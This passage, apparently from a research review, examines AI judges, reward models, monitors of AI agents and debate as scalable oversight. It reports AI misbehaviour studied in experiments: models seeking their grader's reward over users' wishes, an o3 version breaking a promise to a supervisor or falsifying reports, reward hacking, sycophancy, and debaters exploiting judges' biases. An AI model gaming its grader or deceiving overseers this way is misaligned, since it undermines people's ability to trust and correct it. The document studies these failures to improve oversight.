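The false positive rate can also be much higher in use than in testing. Suppose 10,000 of the company's harmless transcripts contain sarcasm or acting, and the monitor flags 90% of them, roughly as the probes did in the stress tests. That adds 9,000 false alarms to the 9,899 from the other 989,900 harmless transcripts. The number of false alarms almost doubles, although only 1% of the transcripts contain sarcasm or acting.

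Long tasks make false alarms more likely if a monitor checks each step separately, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did with AI agents. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest steps and its errors are independent, an agent that behaves honestly for 50 steps has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^50). Errors probably cluster within tasks, which would make the real figure lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

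For half of its alarms to be real, the company's monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 honest transcripts, while catching 90% of the misconduct. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the company would need to run the monitor on about 33,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms.

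## Which remedies make AI judges attend to the claim?

Making a judge harder to distract doesn't necessarily make it better at evaluating content. When GPT-4 Turbo graded answers with a rubric, for instance, it ignored more harmless edits but also missed more factual errors. A good remedy therefore has to maintain or raise both invariance to harmless edits and sensitivity to real errors, but researchers have often tested only invariance.

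### Splitting a reward model's features in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that divides its internal summary of each answer into two parts. The score depends only on the first part, which is meant to hold the features that make an answer good. The second is meant to hold incidental features such as length.

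During training, the first part has to predict which answer people preferred, while a penalty limits how much information it can carry. The two parts together have to contain enough to rebuild the original summary, so the model can't discard the incidental features. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the incidental part alone. Training the model to make this predictor fail pushes information about preferences out of that part.

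Developers don't have to name the incidental features in advance, but the design therefore doesn't guarantee that the first part contains only causes of quality. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, the second predictor will push length out of the incidental part too. Only the limit on information then discourages the model from using length in the score.

In tests, though, CausalRM did resist cues. Its average reward for preferred maths solutions hardly varied with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). The other reward models' averages varied much more and tended to be lower for longer solutions.

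To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred answer about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 percentage points, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7. But the phrase doesn't endorse anyone's opinion, so the test shows resistance to a stock opening rather than to agreement with a mistaken user. Fein and colleagues found that a bias toward actual agreement was much harder to remove than length bias.

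CausalRM also chose the preferred answer more often than an ordinary reward model, on both maths (70.1% against 67.9%) and dialogue (72.3% against 70.6%), so it didn't become steadier by ignoring quality. This is only indirect evidence that it is more sensitive to quality, because surface cues can predict some preference labels.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

Developers often choose one cue, such as length, and try to remove its effect on the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows how this can make a language model rely more on a different cue. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for length:

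new reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

Without the penalty (λ = 0), training barely changed the model's confidence or accuracy. As λ rose to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked.

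Removing a reward model's bonus for length can make a language model hedge less, because hedges take up words and reward models tend to penalise them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward model gives 1 point for a long answer and 0.5 points for a confident one. Before training, half of a language model's answers are long and hedged, and half are short and confident. Under the formula for RLHF that Shapira and colleagues used, with β = 2, 27% of its answers are short and confident after training. If the developers remove the bonus for length and keep the bonus for confidence at 0.5 points, the share becomes 73%.

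This shift happens only if the two cues are correlated. If long and short answers had been equally likely to sound confident, 73% of answers would have sounded confident with or without the length bonus. The cues must also partly indicate quality, so that removing one can do harm, as when a penalty for length also penalises completeness.

Both conditions seem to be common. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter, so rewarding brevity could also reward sycophancy. But in the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

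The experiment used one small language model and one reward model. Trivia accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, so overconfidence may not explain the whole drop. The model may also have been less accurate because shorter answers left it fewer words in which to reason.

Developers can easily miss a substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the language model learns to write new ones during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from a fixed set can tell a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof pairs one corrected reward model with four starting language models. The reward model's test results are the same in all four cases, but training leads to different outcomes.

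The researchers also rechecked a published correction for answer length. Across a whole set of questions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. A system that picks the best of several answers depends on these within-question comparisons.

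The researchers surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, with at least two different starting models, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Measuring correctness also guards against remedies that achieve invariance but make answers worse.

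### Rewards with visible parts

If a reward consists of named parts, developers can look for unwanted preferences before training on it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI grader scores a response on each behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum:

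reward = w1 × score1 + w2 × score2 + ...

The researchers asked three models to rank responses using the constitution, then calculated the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this preference in the weights and replace it with a penalty. In an ordinary reward model, it would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

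Sycophancy is hard to score from a single response, because the model might have given the same answer if the user hadn't stated an opinion. To set the reward, the grader therefore compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

Gaebler and colleagues then trained models on the highest-scoring responses and asked them to rate each text out of 5, once after the user praised it and once after the user criticised it. Larger penalties for sycophancy reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, even though the training texts were poems and maths solutions. However, it measures only how much the user's opinion changes the rating, not whether the rating is accurate.

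A rubric also limits what a reward model can learn. When the researchers added gender bias to preference labels for job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed most of it on to the trained model, while rubric-based ones passed on little. The rubric records whether a response treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so a reward based on it can't directly favour stereotypes.

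The same restriction means that a good quality missing from the rubric doesn't raise the reward. Training could also lead the model to substitute an undesirable behaviour that the rubric doesn't cover. Gaebler and colleagues selected training examples from a fixed pool of responses, so this substitution had less opportunity to appear than it would under reinforcement learning.

### Scoring answers one at a time

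Scoring each answer separately should help if judges sometimes use irrelevant cues to break ties. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or ingratiating without changing its facts. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, but in 9% when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

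Separate scores might be steadier only because they are too coarse to reflect most differences between answers. To check, Tripathi and colleagues used questions with three formatting instructions each, so that a program could verify which answers followed them. They paired answers that followed all three with answers that broke one, two or three. Before any rewriting, separate scoring and direct comparison were both good at identifying the better answer. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of separate scoring barely changed.

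Separate scoring therefore improved invariance without losing sensitivity, at least for formatting mistakes, which are probably easier to notice than an overstated claim. When both answers followed every instruction, separate scores correctly tied 85% to 93% of the time. But they can also tie when one answer is slightly better, which makes them less useful when a developer needs a ranking.

### Evidence before a preference

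Another procedural change is to make the judge gather evidence before stating a preference. In Tapwal and colleagues' version, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting the passages that support each note. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change, and the totals decide the verdict.

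They compared this with ordinary instructions and with a prompt that only told the judge to consider the four criteria. The table shows how often the five judges from their label experiment chose the paraphrase that the researchers labelled as a language model's work, both when the judges saw the labels and when they didn't.

| Procedure | Chosen without labels | Chosen with labels | Ties without labels |
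|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 46–55% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Four criteria | 10–21% | 66–92% | 71–84% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 3–9% | 4–9% | 82–94% |

Listing the criteria helped the judges recognise that the paraphrases were equally good, but most of those ties disappeared when labels were added. Having the judges write down evidence first almost eliminated the effect of the labels. It also reduced the effect of padding. Adding redundant text to one summary shifted at most 2% of verdicts towards that summary, compared with 4% to 11% under ordinary instructions.

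Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so the judges were mostly right to do the same. But a judge that answered "tie" every time would have done just as well, so the experiment shows a large gain in invariance but provides almost no evidence about sensitivity. A better test would include pairs in which one summary contains a factual error.

### One rubric or many criteria?

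Many developers split a judgment into separate criteria. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) explain in *Prosa* that a judge can answer a narrow yes/no question more easily than it can combine many qualities into one number. They cite work in which refined yes/no rubrics made judges more accurate.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found the opposite when AI graders marked school students' argumentative essays and when they rated how far chatbots' replies carried out harmful requests. Each grader used either one complete rubric or a set of weighted sub-criteria. The table shows the average distance from the human experts' grades, adjusted for the length of the scale. Lower values mean closer agreement with the experts.

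| Grader | Essays, one rubric | Essays, split criteria | Harmful replies, one rubric | Harmful replies, split criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |

The single rubric did better in all ten comparisons, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. Splitting the rubric may not be the only cause. An AI model wrote the sub-criteria, and the researchers tuned the weight of each one on artificial answers, so the weights may not have suited real answers.

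When experts had already listed what an answer should contain, AI judges sometimes made smaller errors if they checked each item separately. On biology questions with such lists, this reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble with many criteria at once.

The study shows that extra structure can make grades worse. But it doesn't settle whether a single rubric makes a judge less likely to react to a vivid example, because all of these figures measure agreement with experts, not resistance to cues, and the study included no reasoning models.

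Developers who use several criteria also have to decide whether to show them to the judge together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion at a time, partly to avoid halo effects. The best level of detail for a rubric may depend on the task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks if they include irrelevant criteria.

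A rubric will not help if the judge mostly ignores it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing a criterion's meaning while keeping the conversation and answer the same. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, but the judge was still seriously insensitive to the criterion.

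### Stating the writer's intent first

Researchers have tried to make safety systems respond to purpose instead of vocabulary by teaching GPT-4 the use-mention distinction, using contrastive refusal training, and retraining Anthropic's biology classifier. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to write down the user's intent before labelling a request safe or harmful. They first asked people to do the same for 1,275 difficult requests, writing a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve and then labelling the request.

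Their best classifier, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained with reinforcement learning. It was rewarded only for correct labels, and the reward was larger if its statement of intent matched the human one. Its F1 score averaged 0.836 across five public test sets, compared with 0.818 for a version whose reward ignored the quality of the stated intent. Both versions had to state an intent, so the improvement came from rewarding accurate statements.

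This result is better evidence of sensitivity than most, because a classifier can't raise its F1 score just by becoming more lenient. But although F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, it fell on two of the other test sets. The AI model that checked the intents also agreed with an expert on only 74% of a sample.

A classifier can state a request's intent correctly and still give it the wrong label. Ferrao and colleagues examined 71 harmless requests that a simpler intent-stating classifier had flagged and the best one had passed. In six of them, the two classifiers described the intent in very similar words but gave opposite labels. The simpler one had apparently identified the intent correctly but still based its label on the alarming words in the request.

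### A claim-first procedure for the shark column

The newspaper could combine several of these ideas in its argument grader, as in the procedure proposed below. The results for the separate parts may not hold for the whole procedure.

1. **State the claim, including its scope and strength.** The grader might write: "On this coast, sharks are less dangerous than people believe." If it writes "sharks are not dangerous", it has already made a mistake.
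2. **State the example's role.** The fatal attack shows what people are afraid of. It also proves that sharks can kill, which the columnist accepts, but says almost nothing about how often they do.
3. **Judge the claim.** The grader quotes the figures for attacks, swimmers and drownings, then scores how well they support the claim in step 1.
4. **Swap the example and judge again.** An editor replaces the gory opening with a plain one. The grader repeats the first three steps in a new conversation, so that it can't copy its earlier score.

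The swap tests only whether a grader's judgment stays the same, so the editor should also make a version that keeps the gory opening but omits the drowning figures. The table gives invented results for three graders, each averaged over several runs to reduce noise.

| Version of the column | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Plain opening | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Drowning figures removed | 4 | 4 | 7 |

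Grader A's score changes with the evidence but not with the gore. Grader B's score also changes with the evidence, but it rises when the opening is gripping. Grader C gives the same score whatever the editor changes. If the editor had made only the swap, A and C would have looked equally good.

The first step could introduce errors. Judges often fail to notice when an edit widens a claim or removes a hedge, so a grader might leave out "on this coast" and then mark the columnist down for a broader claim than the column makes. An editor could check the restated claim in a few seconds, much faster than checking the whole grade. The second step might also fail in the way Ferrao and colleagues observed, with the grader describing the attack's role correctly but still letting the gore affect the score, which the swap is meant to catch.

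If the score changes after the swap, the newspaper will know something is wrong but not necessarily which score to use. The plain version's score is probably safer for judging the argument, though an editor should read any column near the pass mark. RAND's results are also a reason to test the procedure on columns that editors have already marked, alongside a grader with one ordinary rubric. If the ordinary grader agrees with the editors as closely and gives the same scores after the swap, the extra steps aren't worth taking.

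## What do these errors mean for using AI to supervise AI?

A newspaper editor can check an AI judge's assessment of a column by reading the column. This becomes harder as AI systems take on work that few people can follow, such as very long programs or specialised research. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, and many methods for doing this rely on AI judges. A judge's errors matter when developers train a model on the judge's scores, use several judges to correct one another, or have a judge decide a debate between two AI systems.

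### Training on a judge's scores

Selecting answers for a high score also selects for anything that inflates the score. Suppose that a judge's score is the answer's quality plus the judge's error, and that the two are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Developers generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score. On average, its score is about 3.5 points above the mean, but half of that is error. A perfect judge would have picked an answer whose quality was, on average, about 2.5 points above the mean.

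If the judge's errors vary twice as much as quality does, the winning answer's score will be about 5.6 points above the mean, but its quality will be only 1.1 points above. The judge is still useful, because the answer it picks is better than average. But developers who look only at the scores will think they have made five times as much progress as they have.

Training mostly averages out random errors over thousands of answers, but not consistent ones, such as the extra credit that many reward models give for length or confidence.

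### Models that side with their grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than exploiting any one cue. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

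Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a model that pleases its grader and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

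grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

A positive gap means that the model's output follows the grader's preference rather than the users'. The documents had to describe users with the opposite preference, because otherwise the model might have treated the grader's preference as the users' too.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that improved its abilities and included no safety training. The average gap over 14 programming tests grew as training went on, whether the grader's opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

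Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, though it could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
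|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. So believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, while believing that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty did not. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

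The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the growth in the programming gap was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and less consistent on the other two. It also describes a check of the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were only 15 and 2 points, respectively.

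This experiment is indirect evidence about surface cues. The researchers told the models what the grader preferred, so we don't know whether the models would have discovered a grader's biases on their own. But a model that believed its grader rewarded confident wording would have a reason to leave out warnings that users need. It might also pass an honesty test only because it expected the tester to reward honesty, so the test would reveal less about how it behaves elsewhere.

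### When several judges make the same mistakes

Developers often ask several judges for a verdict and follow the majority. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three AI judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three make exactly the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so the second and third judges don't improve accuracy.

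Real judges probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 10% of texts, perhaps because a shared cue misleads them, and their other errors are independent.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20.0% |
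| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 20.0% |

With half of the errors shared, no number of extra judges can bring the majority's error rate below 10%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models often made the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a typical single judge. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 98% of the time.

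Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had less correlated errors (r = 0.21) and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

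Wrong labels in the test set may explain part of the correlation between the strongest models' errors. If a label is wrong, three judges that all give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges that matched 92% of the labels would still appear to have errors with a correlation of about 0.43. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels, the correlation among the weaker judges hardly changed. But wrong labels would matter much more for the strongest models, because they make so few errors.

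*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had better labels, because 100 people had judged each item. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models' errors were independent, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

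Many of these sentence pairs also divided people, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models sided with a human minority. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 votes. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, although this comparison favours people because the annotators' own majority defined the right answers.

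#### Do different judges help?

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference in either study. In Kohli's study, the correlation between models averaged 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within the same family. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent, but that helps only if the added judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open ones. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three leading models alone. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better than those three (71.3% against 68.0%).

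Neither study identifies what caused the shared errors, so surface cues may account for few or many of them. But one such cue, confident wording, affected all six AI reviewers tested by Vasu and colleagues in the same way. Each scored confident versions of papers above hedged ones more often than the reverse, so averaging their scores would not have removed that preference.

#### Agreement as a filter for training data

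Shared errors are especially harmful if developers keep only the training examples on which their judges agree. If three judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, about 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. If half of each judge's errors are shared, as in the middle column above, about 14% are wrong, and nearly all of those come from the shared blind spot. The filter removes the scattered errors but keeps the consistent ones, which are the easiest for a model to learn.

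### How debate is supposed to help

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so a judge could choose correctly between debaters who know more than the judge does.

Debate could especially help with misleading examples. If one debater used the fatal attack in the shark column as evidence that sharks are a serious danger, the other could point out that one death is almost no evidence of how often such attacks happen. But if the judge found the attack persuasive anyway, both debaters would have a reason to look for gory stories.

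### Weak judges on tasks they can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, another instance of the same model, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

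Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, raising a measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution the more important error to prevent in training, because rewarding it teaches flawed reasoning, while failing to reward a right solution only misses a chance to teach.

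In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. For example, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarise what the debaters had said instead. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the pattern suggests that developers should test both the critic and the judge before relying on debate.

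The rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and used fewer resources than a full debate.

### People and models judging factual claims

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about little-known developments in science and technology. In one, the judge had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two answers over three rounds. The judges chose an answer before reading the debate and again afterward.

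In the debate group, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, where one model argued for one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. This supports debate, but less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests. The researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about each topic, but the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. More than half of its gain only brought it up to that level. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 people, so its final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and isn't clearly better than chance.

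The results for AI judges were mixed. When their instructions included no belief about the topic, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a significant change), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some other models improved significantly when their instructions did include a belief. People gained more from debate than most models did, but GPT-5.2 was still a far better judge than people after the debate. The leading models probably already knew many of the answers, so debate could add little.

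Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When the judges in a panel were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and discussed the debate, the majority's view tended to win whether or not it was right. In panels of three, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so discussion favoured the right answer.

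### Debaters who use biased arguments

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win people over by exploiting their biases. Two AI systems accused different suspects in a detective story, one guilty and one innocent. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or repeated appeals to a framing from the opening. They rewrote the correct side as often as the incorrect one. Each of the 369 participants judged one of 68 debates without reading the original story.

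The rewritten speeches shifted people's verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate in Liu and colleagues' study, about 59% sided with the biased debater. Each side was manipulated about equally often, so the figure would have been about 50% if the rewriting had no effect. Liu and colleagues also report that people sided with the biased debater in 62% of the free-text responses about these debates (121 of 196), but this is a weaker measure of the effect because it covers only people who chose to explain their verdict.

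Speaking order mattered more than any of these styles. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second.

One story resembles the problem of salient examples. Someone has stolen a diamond necklace, and one suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. The real clue is the thief's heel marks in the carpet. Of the people who explained their verdict, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence such as the marks were right (29 of 34), compared with 25% of the others (4 of 16). Many of those who got it wrong reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. Across all four stories, though, people who relied on physical evidence sided with the biased debater about as often as everyone else.

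#### Selecting debates that had already moved a model

Before using a manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues had six language models judge both it and the unmanipulated version. They kept the manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the biased side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again.

Models selected the debates and human participants judged them, so the result isn't circular. However, the 8.6 points describe only the debates that passed this selection. If people and models respond to similar tricks, those debates were more persuasive than typical ones, and the average biased argument would move people less. The study therefore shows that some biased arguments can sway people in a debate, but not how often a biased argument would succeed.

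A rewritten speech might also have passed because its argument was better. The longer speeches, for example, added a supporting reason, which could legitimately change a verdict. Showing people the rejected debates too would reveal how much the selection mattered, and comparing each biased speech with an equally strong unbiased one would help isolate the bias.

However, training debaters to win against an AI judge would also select the arguments that persuade it, over far more attempts. The selected debates may therefore be a better guide to how trained debaters would argue than a random sample, although the debaters in them were following instructions and had not learned the tricks themselves.

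#### Why the debate results differ

The judges differed in how easily they could check what the debaters said. In the programming and logic tasks, a judge could test a critic's claim against the problem. People judging the detective stories knew only the facts that the debaters chose to present, and most people judging the technology questions knew little that they could test the arguments against. An opponent can point out that a detail is irrelevant or a claim is false, but this helps only if the judge can tell which debater is right. This explanation is tentative because none of these three studies varied how easily a judge could check the same claims.

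Earlier experiments suggest it is also incomplete. Elasky and colleagues describe tests in which judges answered questions about a passage of text. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy when the judge could read the passage, so some of the benefit probably came from giving the judge missing evidence rather than from better checking.

The detective study also didn't test a biased adviser without an opponent. One might have swayed people by more than 8.6 points, in which case debate would have reduced the problem without removing it.

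None of these three experiments trained the debaters. Carro and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 that did. In one, by Kenton and colleagues, training through debate led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) than standard training on AI feedback. In the other, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge made answers to maths problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.
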